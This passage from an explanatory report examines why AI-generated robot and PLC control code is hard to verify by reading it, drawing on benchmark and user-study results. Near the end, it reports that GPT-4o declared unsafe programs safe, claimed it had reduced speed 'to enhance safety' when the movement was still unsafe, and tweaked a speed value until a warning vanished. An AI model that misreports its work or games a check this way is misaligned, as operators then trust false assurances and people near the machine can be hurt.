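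Both lines look right. To find the fault, a reader has to know both conventions, and neither is in the program. Other software has its own conventions, such as the graphics library OpenGL, which often uses right, up and backward. If the camera isn't mounted at the base, the program also has to correct for the distance between them. If the camera is on a moving part, that correction changes while the program runs.

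ROS does some of this work. Kate and colleagues describe a small wheeled robot with 13 frames, which allow 156 conversions from one frame to another. The programmer supplies 12 of them, and ROS derives the rest by chaining those 12. The programmer has far fewer chances to make a mistake, but a mistake in one of the 12 affects every conversion that passes through it. The names can also be misleading. The conversion that ROS programmers call "map to odom" (odom is the frame fixed at the robot's starting point) turns positions in the odom frame into positions in the map frame.

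One fault that Kate and colleagues found was in code that connected ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from a robot's camera while working out where the camera is. ORB-SLAM2 uses different axis directions from ROS, so the code had to switch to ORB-SLAM2's directions, convert from the camera's frame to the map's, and switch back. It left out the last step. Each remaining line was correct on its own. The lines built and multiplied several tables of numbers that represent rotations, and a reader would have had to follow the directions through the whole multiplication to notice that they ended up pointing the wrong way.

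Such faults are common in published code. Kate and colleagues wrote a program that looks for clashing frames and ran it on 180 public ROS projects. It reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were genuine. They told developers about 52 of them and got 18 replies. In 15 cases, the developers confirmed or fixed the fault. The programmers had missed these problems, though they had presumably at least reread their code. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the 154 would make a robot move dangerously, or how many similar faults other readers had already caught.

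Language models make these mistakes too. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) examined code that AI models wrote to calculate where a robot should move. Earlier versions of Alibaba's Qwen models often applied a conversion in the wrong direction or mixed up two ways of writing quaternions. Such errors affected 47% to 82% of the calculations they ran, depending on the group of models. Software that puts a quaternion's scalar part first reads (1, 0, 0, 0) as "no rotation", while software that puts it last reads the same numbers as "half a turn". A reader can't tell which is meant without looking up the software that receives them.

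### Timing

A program can use the right units and frames, give its commands in the right order, and still go wrong because a machine takes time to obey. In these lines for a PLC, a gripper should take hold of a part before a lift raises it:

`Grip := TRUE;`

`GripTimer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);`

`IF GripTimer.Q THEN Lift := TRUE; END_IF;`

The first line tells the gripper to close. The second starts a timer, whose output Q becomes true 150 milliseconds later. The third then starts the lift. The program relies on that delay being long enough for the gripper to take hold of the part, and never checks that it has.

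The table follows a fast gripper and a slow one through the same program. All of the times are invented.

| Time after the close command | Gripper that needs 0.12 seconds | Gripper that needs 0.18 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 seconds | Holds the part | Still closing |
| 0.15 seconds | Lift starts, with the part | Lift starts, without the part |
| 0.18 seconds | Part is on its way up | Jaws finish closing after the lift has left |

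With the slow gripper, the part stays behind. On a real machine, the jaws might instead catch it by an edge and drop it later from a height. Both columns could also describe the same gripper at different times, since a pneumatic gripper may slow down as it wears or when the air pressure falls. The program might therefore work perfectly in the operator's first test run and fail months later with no change to the code.

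If the gripper has a sensor that detects when it is holding something, the program can wait for that instead:

`IF Holding THEN Lift := TRUE; END_IF;`

This version closes the loop, because the lift now depends on what has happened to the part. But someone who reads the version with the timer will see nothing wrong. The program closes the gripper, waits, and lifts. Only the number 150 looks suspicious, and to judge it, a reader needs to know how slow the gripper can be.

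The fixed-wait example comes from *PLCWorld*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models) that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built to catch such failures. *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, the benchmark in the first section, compared a program's outputs with those of a reference program. *PLCWorld* instead runs the program in a closed loop with a simulated plant and records what happens to the equipment and the parts.

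The benchmark has 100 tasks, half on moving devices and half on picking up, moving and handing over parts. In the 30 easy tasks, the program has to manage a single function, such as gripping one product. In the 40 medium tasks, it has to coordinate several functions within one job, and in the 30 hard tasks, it has to coordinate several jobs that share equipment. In one hard task, the program has to assemble, inspect and rework products on a shared turning table, and every tool must be clear of the table before it turns.

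Kim and colleagues run each program under several conditions, such as different starting positions, device speeds or orders in which requests arrive. This gives 473 cases, each combining one task with one condition. The task description gives the model the range of possible values but not the exact ones. In a basic gripping task, for example, the model is told that the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to respond. The researchers' own programs completed all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule, so every case can be completed safely. Four automation engineers reviewed the descriptions, and the researchers revised 18 of them in response.

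The benchmark has three main measures:

Success rate = S / N

Safety violation rate = V / R

Execution gap = B / A

N is the total number of cases, and S is the number in which the plant reached its goal in time and in the required way. R is the number in which the program ran on the plant, and V is the number of those in which it broke at least one safety rule, for example by moving something against an interlock. A is the number in which the program passed a basic check, which covers only its structure, its inputs and outputs, and whether it uses supported commands. B is the number of those in which the task failed, the program broke a safety rule, or both.

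OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, for a total of 1,419 cases. It completed 83.96% of the easy cases and 24.51% of the hard ones. Of the 1,393 cases that passed the basic check, 520 failed or broke a safety rule. This share, called the execution gap, was 37.33% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 31% to 88% for the other five models. The gap is partly due to how undemanding the basic check is, but an operator gets similar information when a program loads without an error message.

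In 289 of the 520 cases, the program failed to do its job but broke no safety rule, often because it never finished. In another 215 it failed and broke a rule, and in 16 it completed the job but broke a rule on the way. GPT-5.5 therefore broke a safety rule in 231 of the 1,393 cases, or about 17%. On the hard movement tasks, it did so in 65% of the cases that ran. An operator is most likely to misjudge the 16 cases where the program completed the job, because the part ends up in the right place.

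When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline, GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose only from 62.65% to 63.99%. This suggests that most of the failed programs weren't just slow, and some were probably waiting for a signal that could never arrive.

The results don't represent the best AI can do now. Each model had to write its program in one go, without tools, test runs or feedback, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 now exist. Kim and colleagues also tried four published methods that let GPT-5.5 check and correct its own work. These brought no consistent improvement, and in one case the program and the properties used to test it shared the same mistake. But none of the methods showed the model what its program did in the simulated plant. A coding agent that could run the gripper program with a slow gripper would be much more likely to notice that the part had stayed behind.

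The benchmark has other limits. Kim and colleagues haven't compared the simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, and the simulation doesn't model contact forces, so a part can't slip or bend. The benchmark also counts only violations of rules written into the task. More importantly for operators, nobody reviewed the programs, so the results show how often generated code contained a problem but don't show how often a reader would have missed it.

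A reader with the task description could catch some of these faults. If the description lists a gripper closing time of up to 0.20 seconds, the reader can see that a wait of 0.15 seconds is too short. But PLCWorld's descriptions are much more thorough than an ordinary prompt. Someone who types "pick up the part and lift it" has probably never measured the gripper's closing time, and may not realise that it matters.

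### Facts about the plant that the text does not contain

The gripper's closing time is one of many physical facts that control code depends on but may not mention. These lines should put a bottle on a shelf:

`arm.move_to(bottle)`

`gripper.close()`

`arm.move_to(shelf)`

`gripper.open()`

Readers can't tell whether the code is safe by rereading it, because safety depends on whether the arm can reach the bottle, whether the gripper approaches at an angle that lets it grip, how heavy and slippery the bottle is, and whether anyone is standing between the bottle and the shelf.

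In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write code for a simulated robot arm and looked at why it failed. The models are now old (the OpenAI ones range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o), so the failure rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still instructive. A reader could spot some of them in the code. In one task, the code opened the gripper before the arm had reached the rubbish bin, so the rubbish fell in the wrong place. In other cases, the code was unusable because the model had mixed explanations into it.

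Two other kinds of failure depended on facts outside the text. Sometimes the code sent the arm towards an object that the camera could see but the arm couldn't reach, and the arm got stuck at the edge of its range. In other cases the arm reached the right place at the wrong angle, because its path-planning software treated the gripper and the object each as a single point. When the task was to open a wine bottle, the gripper usually arrived near the cap but out of line with it, and sometimes pushed the bottle away or damaged it. With the most detailed instructions, the eight models succeeded in 27% of attempts at this task on average, compared with 84% when they only had to grasp an object.

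More detailed instructions removed many of the mistakes in the order of steps, and wrong angles then became the main cause of failure. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check code by reading it, because the faults that went away were the ones a reader could have seen. The result comes from one experiment with older models, but we would expect it if models get better at writing programs faster than they get information about the machines.

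Newer experiments still find failures that depend on the surroundings. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists cases where an object was out of reach, something blocked the path, or the arm would have left its permitted area. In others, the code referred to an object that wasn't in the scene, such as a drawer, though the same code would be fine in a scene that had one.

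Fixed numbers can cause similar trouble. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) sorted the failures of robot programs by the smallest change that would have prevented each one. One group of failures came from fixed limits on the size of objects or the width of the grip. Consider this line:

`if 0.02 < width < 0.08: gripper.close()`

One line of control code closes a robot's gripper on anything between two and eight centimetres wide. The line is equally clear in any workshop, but whether it is safe depends on what comes near the gripper. It would be a sensible precaution if that were only parts about five centimetres wide. If people hand parts to the robot, the line is dangerous, because fingers are about two centimetres wide.

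The neatness of code doesn't indicate whether it is safe. In *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, Chen, Su and Cummings (2025) asked six models from early 2025 to write programs that find a route around obstacles. With one method, the programs from three of the models never checked the edges of the map, so a route could leave the area. The researchers also used a tool to score how well the programs followed Python's style rules, and the scores were unrelated to whether the programs were correct.

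In the same experiment, Chen, Su and Cummings asked the models for programs based on the Voronoi method, which plans routes as far as possible from every obstacle. None of the models managed it. Five wrote programs that found a route by other methods, and some of these loaded a Voronoi library but never used it. Someone who wanted plenty of clearance around a drone could see the word Voronoi near the top of the file and easily think the program provided it. In this case a careful reader could have found the problem, because the code shows that the library is never used.

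Even a program's own log may not show what physically happened. *Embodied Turing Machines* classified failures using logs of each program's measurements, but checked its examples against videos of the robot because the logs didn't settle what had happened. For example, a program that measures the gripper's width can record a successful grasp while the object is slipping out. The researchers could watch the video afterwards, but an operator who has only the code must decide whether to run it before any video exists.

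## What people understand of code an AI wrote for them

Someone who has just had an AI write a program knows more about it than a stranger who opens the file, because they wrote the prompt, saw the code appear, and may have asked for changes. It is less clear how close their understanding comes to that of someone who wrote the code themselves. Several research groups have studied this by having people program with and without AI and then testing them on the code. The programs were ordinary software, such as small calculations and web pages, and all the participants could program.

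### Own code, generated code and unseen code

Oertel and colleagues, whose mutation test was mentioned in the first section, made the most direct comparison. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each person wrote one program by hand, produced one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition so that an easy task wouldn't favour one condition.

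Participants thought the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to study their programs unusually closely. They learned that they had to find faults only after their programs had passed the researchers' tests. The researchers had put four mutations into each of a participant's two programs and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants could see the task description next to the code while they searched, but they couldn't run anything.

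| | Code they wrote | Code they generated | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Marks placed on correct code | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Average time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |

Using the assistant saved about ten minutes of programming and added about half a minute to the fault search, but the share of faults that people missed rose from 11.5% to 20%. An operator who presses start after the search runs the program with the missed faults in it.

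The data are compatible with people needing anywhere from 1% to 38% less time to find each fault in code they wrote themselves than in code an AI generated for them, so the size of that difference is rather uncertain. The difference between generated code and code they had not seen before is much clearer, with people needing 40% to 62% less time per fault in the generated code. Writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together evidently leaves people with some understanding.

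An operator who works with a chat assistant and tries out its code therefore roughly matches the middle column. An operator who receives a finished program from a colleague, or from a coding agent that wrote and tested it alone, is closer to the last column, because they know what the program is for but had no part in making it. In that position, programmers missed a third of the faults, and about one in eight of the places they marked as faulty was correct code. An operator who changed that code could break a working program.

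The result for unseen code probably overstates how well people find faults, because participants knew there were some. They had a reason to keep looking after finding the first one, and it is hard to read a short method with four or five faults without noticing any. The faults were also fairly visible. Each mutation changed existing code, so nobody had to notice a missing check like the one for the conveyor's guard. On the other hand, participants couldn't run the program, as an operator with a simulator can.

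The assistant was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode off. In their trials it never solved the grading task on the first attempt, so people probably had to work on its code. The researchers mention that a stronger model would leave people less to do, so they might understand less, but it might also write code closer to what they expected, which would make it easier to follow.

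Participants also rated their understanding before the fault search. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 rated their own code and the generated code equally, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. In interviews afterwards, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write. By then they knew the purpose of the experiment, which may have influenced their answers. Still, people seem able to know that they understand generated code less well in general without noticing it in a particular program.

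The participants didn't use the time they saved to check the code, either. Screen recordings show they ran their programs and tests about as often in both conditions. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." When code controls a physical machine, a mistake can cause problems as soon as the program runs.

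### Larger programs

Single-method tasks may understate how hard it is to understand AI-written code, since a person can reread the whole program in a minute. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, used longer tasks. The 69 participants were students, researchers and professional developers. Each had up to 75 minutes for each of two tasks, such as building a gift-list program or adding features to the game Snake, and could use any AI tools for one task and none for the other.

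After each job, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the participant's code. Some were about where the program did a certain thing, and others were about how it worked or why the participant had chosen an approach. The researchers discarded 120 of 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless and graded the answers by hand. Participants could look at their code while answering but couldn't use AI.

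The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without, a difference of about one wrong answer, since people had seven or eight valid questions on average. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by six percentage points (plausible range: one to eleven). People also seemed to answer more slowly after using AI, but that difference disappeared in stricter analyses.

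The loss varied widely between groups. Undergraduates did almost equally well with and without AI. Master's students who had to write a set of software tests, the task where AI helped most, averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. Only twelve students did that task, some with AI and some without, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

People without AI typically finished about a third of the work and answered questions only about the parts they had written, which were presumably the parts they understood best. AI users answered questions about features they might never have got working alone, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. The comparison is still realistic for operators, because AI lets them run programs they couldn't have written, and they need to understand those programs.

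Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment to test whether people learn something they can use in their next program. As Oertel and colleagues describe it, 52 developers worked with a Python library that was new to them, and those who had AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. The difference was largest on debugging questions, according to *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025). Those questions are the part of the quiz closest to an operator's task of finding what is wrong with a program.

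### Which kinds of understanding people lose

A low comprehension score can mean that someone has forgotten what their code looks like, or that they can't tell what it will do. Only the second is directly dangerous when the code runs on a physical machine. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *(Im)Paired Programming*.

In one study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses, on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the code or adapt the snippets themselves. Afterwards, the students answered up to twelve multiple-choice questions about their own code. They couldn't open their files, but some questions showed them a piece of the code.

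| Type of question | Coding agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out names that appear in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognising their code next to an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Saying what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predicting what a change to the code would do | 74% | 75% |

Agent users did little better than chance at recognising their own code. They were much worse than the other group at explaining its purpose, but just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is the kind of understanding an operator needs most. This is the opposite of the pattern suggested in the first section, where an AI's explanations could give people the easier kinds of understanding without the ability to predict.

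This is good news for operators if it holds up, but each student answered at most three prediction questions. The results are compatible with a true difference of about 17 percentage points in either direction. The questions may also have been too easy, as Balepur and colleagues suggest. One showed students the instruction that centred the page and asked what would happen without it. To foresee the conveyor accident, however, someone has to think of the open guard unprompted.

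Balepur and colleagues also suggest that agent users may have understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. This is plausible because the users could watch the page in a preview window while the agent worked on it. Several said the preview made them less inclined to review the code. Unlike a web page in a preview, a robot that misbehaves can do harm.

In a second task, everyone had to add features with help only from the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with a better program and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The model can't prove that poorer understanding caused the loss, but it shows how a good program can hide that its owner doesn't understand it well.

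### Experiments that found little or no difference

Other experiments found no clear loss of understanding. Qiao and colleagues asked 15 graduate students to add features to an existing sports application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students completed the first step in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. Scores on questions about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

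Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, so we would expect their scores to rise. Copilot may have cancelled out that gain, but it's impossible to tell with only 15 people. The questions were also about the existing application, which nobody in the experiment had written, rather than the new code. A tool that writes new code would have less effect on how well people know the old code.

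Participants scored low with or without Copilot. When asked what would happen if someone removed a piece of code, they got 57% of the points without Copilot and 50% with it. Even programmers who had just spent half an hour changing the application by hand often couldn't predict its behaviour.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, tested 21 students on a web shop with about 250 files. Some used ChatGPT to build a registration function, while the others had only ordinary web resources. Both groups then built a similar login function without outside help. After each task, they sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about it. Oertel and colleagues report that comprehension did not differ in any major way between the two groups.

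Alakmeh and colleagues think this average hides large differences between people. Some participants understood and planned their changes and could carry them out alone. Others understood the system and made their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out. A third group let the AI direct the work, finished quickly with its help, and understood little. The researchers may well be right, but they defined the groups partly from performance data and questionnaires in the same experiment, so it isn't surprising that the groups also differed in understanding. Testing this would require a new experiment that sorts people by how they use AI before measuring what they understand.

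In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, developers tried to repair a registration function in a 35,000-line program. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT*). In each group, the researchers rated one person's understanding as high, three people's as medium and one person's as low. With groups this small, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

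Two cases from that experiment are more informative than the ratings. One participant misunderstood how the web page connected to the rest of the program and repeated the mistake in the prompts. ChatGPT's advice then relied on the same mistake, and the participant never got the program to work. Another misread correct advice and changed the wrong function. ChatGPT repeated the advice until the participant saw what had gone wrong.

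An assistant can either correct a person's mental model or reinforce its errors. Correcting it is easier when the mistake is visible, as it was when ChatGPT could tell from the code and the error message that the change was wrong. If an operator wrongly tells an assistant that a sensor reports centimetres, there may be nothing in the program to contradict them. An agent that can look up the sensor's manual or read live values is more likely to notice the mistake.

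### AI as an explainer

Most participants in these experiments used AI to get a job done, not to learn how a program worked. Ten of the 15 people in the Copilot experiment said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, but one participant said they had only asked it to help search the code. This result isn't good evidence that AI can't explain code.

Researchers have built tools to help people understand code. Qiao and colleagues mention GILT, which explains whatever code a programmer selects, and Ivie, which places short explanations next to newly generated code. Alakmeh and colleagues cite early work in which assistants built into programming software made people more successful at tasks that required understanding code. In an experiment with 16 developers that Oertel and colleagues cite, a diagram of an agent-written project shifted the developers' understanding towards how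 its parts relate. Such a diagram could help people understand control code, where danger often comes from how two harmless-looking parts work together.

Six of the agent users in the web game experiment asked the agent to explain the code. They averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, slightly less than agent users overall. Six people are too few to show whether the explanations helped, and they may have asked because they were already confused.

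An explanation is also limited by the information the AI has. The AI can describe the gripper program's 150-millisecond wait, but it can't determine whether that is long enough unless someone has measured the gripper. A good explanation would include an instruction for the operator to check this.

### Why writing code helps people understand it

The usual explanation for the losses is that people form their mental model of a program by building it, which fits Naur's view that programmers build a theory of their program as they write it. Someone who writes a grade calculator by hand has to choose the order of the comparisons, may get it wrong, and then has to work out why, while someone who receives a working calculator from an AI does none of this. Five people in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues thought their earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for mutations.

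Psychologists call the wider pattern cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a calendar, to reduce the mental work of a task. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which offloading improved performance on the task but worsened it on a surprise memory test. The harm almost vanished when people had to offload but knew the memory test was coming.

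If code works the same way, people lose understanding partly because they don't expect to need it. The participants who searched for mutations weren't warned that they would have to. In the web game experiment, only 16% said they had expected to extend their program. The Copilot users had already taken one comprehension test and could expect a second, which may be partly why their scores hardly fell. An operator who knows they will have to answer for a program before starting the machine might also remember more of it, though nobody has tested this.

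In the mutation experiment, people did best on code they had written, worse on code they had generated and worst on code they had never seen, which supports the idea that building matters. Each person worked under all three conditions, so differences in ability can't explain the pattern. But memory explains part of it. People attributed 34% of the mutations they found in generated code to memory, compared with 59% in their own code. Memory fades, and the participants searched for mutations in the same session in which they wrote the code. After a program has run for a year, the person who wrote it may have much less of an advantage over a stranger.

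### Ways of working that preserve understanding

How well people understand the code seems to depend on how they use AI, as well as on whether they use it. In the mutation experiment, people took longer to find each fault the more of their final program came from the AI and the more of the task description they had copied into their prompts. Among the agent users Balepur and colleagues studied, those who put a request into technical terms averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, while those who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65%. The two groups had scored about the same on an earlier test of their programming knowledge.

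Reviewing habits show a similar pattern. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, while those who accepted them by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the earlier knowledge test, so their care may not fully explain their higher scores. Agent users whose programs were shorter and had fewer comments also understood them better.

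Qiao and colleagues split their participants into halves by comprehension score and compared their screen recordings. After writing or inserting some code, the higher-scoring half went back to look at the code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring half spent 8% of the session reading Copilot's responses, while the lower-scoring half spent 24%. Reading an AI's responses about a program evidently doesn't guarantee understanding, and checking the AI's code against the rest of the program may help more.

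These are all correlations. People who already understand a program find it easier to write a technical prompt or check a change, so the good habits may be a result of understanding rather than its cause. The comparison between the agent and the restricted chatbot is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two tools. Having to write or adapt the code preserved recall and knowledge of its purpose. Even the agent users who reviewed every file didn't reach the chatbot group's average.

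Chatbot users had that protection, but they were slower and got less of the game working. Agent users recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. One student in the chatbot group asked what the point of learning all this was "when the AI can build it out for you", and a firm setting up a production line may well ask the same question.

Seven of the programmers whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they ask for small portions of code at a time, and six said they spend extra time working through it. An operator who can't program could similarly ask first for the part that closes the gripper, and say what they expect it to do before adding the lift. Qiao and colleagues suggest that teachers have students make predictions about code before they consult AI, but they haven't tested whether this works.

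### What might differ with a machine

The programs in these experiments produced text, numbers and web pages rather than controlling physical machines, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants. People might read code more carefully if it were about to move a robot arm next to them, but they might also be more eager to see it run.

People could lose more understanding by not writing control code themselves than by not writing a grade calculator. Someone who writes the gripper program by hand has to choose a number for the timer, which gives them a reason to find out how fast the gripper closes. Someone who accepts 150 milliseconds from an AI doesn't have that reason, so they may learn less about the machine as well as the code. However, an operator who has worked beside a machine for ten years has a detailed mental model of it, while the students were new to their game. That operator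 could recognise a dangerous movement if they knew the program was going to make it.

The comparison with self-written code also makes little sense for operators who can't program, because they could never have written the code themselves. Some would previously have run a specialist's program that they had never seen. They may understand more of a program they generate with a chat assistant, since they at least have to describe the task and look at the answers. Others would have guided the robot arm through its task by hand and so known every movement in advance, but they can run generated code without knowing the movements.

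## What non-specialists catch when an AI programs a robot

An operator who can't judge a program by reading it can still watch what it does, first in simulation and then on the machine. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of how well this works. In the study, 18 adults programmed a UR3e, a small robot arm from Universal Robots, by chatting with an AI model.

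The participants, aged 19 to 68, came from a university mailing list. The researchers didn't require them to be novices, so a few may have been able to program. After a ten-minute tutorial, they had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks. In the recycling task, the arm had to throw away several objects without hitting anything. In the sorting task, it had to separate apples by ripeness for making jam. Preparing breakfast was the hardest task because it took many steps and people had to keep track of where everything was.

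Participants described what they wanted a robot arm to do, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a program from ready-made commands such as `move_to(x,y,z)` and `open_gripper()`. Everyone could replay a simulation next to the chat, ask for changes, and then run the program on the real arm. Half also had a panel of automatic checks that warned about bad movements, with a button that asked the model to fix the problem.

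### How the five checks work

The checks don't use the text of the program. They go through a record of the simulated movement, which lists the arm's joint angles, the positions of its parts and the distances between them at each moment. The joint-speed check works like this:

1. It takes two neighbouring entries in the record and calculates the time between them.
2. It uses the joint angles to work out where a fixed point on each part of the arm was at both moments.
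3. It divides the distance each point moved by the time between the entries, which gives a speed.
4. If the speed is above the robot's maximum, it reports an error and stops. If the speed is only above a lower, recommended limit, it notes a warning and carries on to the next part or the next pair of entries.

If t in the `movej` line from the first section is changed from 0 to 1, the arm makes a quarter turn in one second. A point 0.8 metres from the turning joint then moves at an average of 1.57 × 0.8, or about 1.26 metres a second. If the record has an entry every 0.02 seconds, the point moves about 2.5 centimetres between entries, and dividing that distance by the time gives the same speed. The recommended limit in Kim and colleagues' example is 1 metre a second, so the check would give a warning. A person who reads the line sees v=1.05, calculates a speed of 0.84 metres a second, and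 concludes that the movement is within the limit.

The collision check draws a box around the gripper and around each object, and reports an error if two boxes overlap or a warning if they come close. The pinch-point check looks for parts of the arm that come close enough together to trap a hand. The gripper check looks for "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point. The space check calculates the volume the arm sweeps through. It gives a warning if this exceeds half of the permitted workspace and an error if the arm leaves the workspace.

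These checks can miss serious dangers. The collision check covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could hit a shelf without triggering a warning. None of the checks accounts for where people are standing.

### What the scores show

The researchers ran all five checks on every participant's programs, even if the participant couldn't see the checks. A program got two points for each check it passed, one for a warning and none for an error, for a total of 0 to 10.

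| Task | Average score with checks | Average score without checks | Difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 1.7 (−1.1 to 4.4) |

The differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant, but the difference on the breakfast task wasn't. The evidence for a benefit is rather weak, because even the first two would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

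The comparison is also biased towards the group with checks, because the score came from the same checks that this group could see. Someone who keeps changing a program until the warnings disappear will score better even if the warnings are unimportant. No robotics expert validated the checks, and the researchers class two of them, space and spearing, as measures of performance rather than safety.

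The scores of the group without checks are more informative, since these people couldn't aim for a good score. On the two easier tasks, their programs lost about four and a half points on average. Since an error takes off two points, at least two of the five checks must have found a problem in a typical program. On the breakfast task, a program with five warnings and no errors would have scored 5, so an average of 3.89 means some programs had errors. People had watched these programs in simulation, or at least could have, but the problems remained at the end.

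The results don't show whether people missed the problems or noticed them and carried on. Nobody asked participants whether they thought a program was safe. They had ten minutes to finish a task, so someone who saw the arm pass close to an object may have decided the program was good enough. Some problems are also hard to see on a screen, where an arm moving at 1.26 metres a second might look normal.

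GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably write programs with fewer of these problems. That would make operators safer, but it wouldn't make them better at noticing the problems that remain.

People might have noticed more by watching the real arm than the simulation. However, the gripper had faults during these runs, so participants saw the arm move but couldn't watch the whole task properly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people notice when they stand next to a moving robot.

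### What people did with the warnings

People didn't always remove a danger after seeing a warning about it. Even with the checks, programs for the two easier tasks lost more than three points on average. Participants chose which checks to run, mostly collisions, joint speed and space. One wasn't concerned about joint speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. That would be a good reason in a factory with a barrier, but the program doesn't ensure there is one. Another participant wanted to finish the task first and saw the checks as later fine-tuning.

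One participant who pressed the fix button said of the result, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in," and added that they would just press the button again if the fix didn't work. This is a fairly reasonable way to use the tool, though it looks like automation bias. If the checks run again after each fix, pressing the button until the warnings stop will remove the problems the checks cover. But it won't fix problems they miss, such as the arm's elbow hitting a shelf, and the person learns very little about what the arm will do.

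The fixes could also be poor. One participant's robot arm got stuck avoiding an object when the obvious solution was to go over it. When GPT-4o got a warning about speed, it repeatedly changed the number in a `reduce_speed` command until the warning went away, instead of planning a different movement. The researchers attribute this partly to the small set of commands available to the model. Several participants preferred to type their own corrections because the button gave them too little control. Others learned from the fixes; one realised that changing a number would change how the arm moved.

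The two groups gave similar ratings for usability, satisfaction and mental effort, even though people without checks had worse scores for their programs. With nine people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up, but the result fits the earlier finding that people can't take into account problems they haven't noticed.

### Asking the model to check itself

Operators without such checks could ask the chat assistant whether its program is safe. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this before the experiment with people. They put the safety rules into GPT-4o's instructions and told it to revise any code that might break them. For comparison, they had it write programs for the same three tasks and revise them using reports from the external checks. It had up to five attempts in both cases.

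When the rules were in its instructions, the model declared its programs finished after two or three attempts, and they scored 6.3 on average. With the external checks, it used all five attempts, and its programs averaged 7.7. The programs the model described as safe still included collisions, high speeds and badly angled grippers. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety", but the movement was still unsafe.

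There were only three tasks, and both methods scored 8 on the sorting task. The external checks also had an advantage because they produced the score. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because the model had to infer the movement from the code, as a human reader would, while the checks measured it. An assistant's assurance that a program is safe is therefore weak evidence unless the assistant has run the program in a simulation and examined the movement. Neither method reliably removed pinch points, which the checks could detect but the model often couldn't fix.

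### Predicting success from a simulation

*PerceptTwin* (2026) describes an experiment in which 93 participants predicted whether a robot's plan would succeed. They always saw a picture of the scene, along with either a video of a three-dimensional scan of the scene or a video of a simulated robot carrying out the plan.

Some of the plans contained a step the robot couldn't carry out. In one, a robot with a single arm picked up a mug and then couldn't open the fridge because its gripper was full. In other plans, every step worked, but the result could be wrong, such as a tower with its blocks in the wrong order.

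The simulation clearly helped people recognise the impossible plans. People also did better with it when the only question was whether the result would be right, but that improvement could easily have been chance. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulation could display an error message when a step failed, while people had to spot a wrong result themselves. But only two questions concerned wrong results, so the difference is uncertain. Participants also judged whether plans would succeed, not whether they were safe, and they saw plans rather than code.

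The researchers suggest that people misjudged the fridge plan because they were thinking of their own bodies. A person can hold a mug in one hand and open a fridge with the other. The participants knew the robot had one arm, but the words "pick up" may have made them picture a human doing it.

### What people wrongly assume about robots

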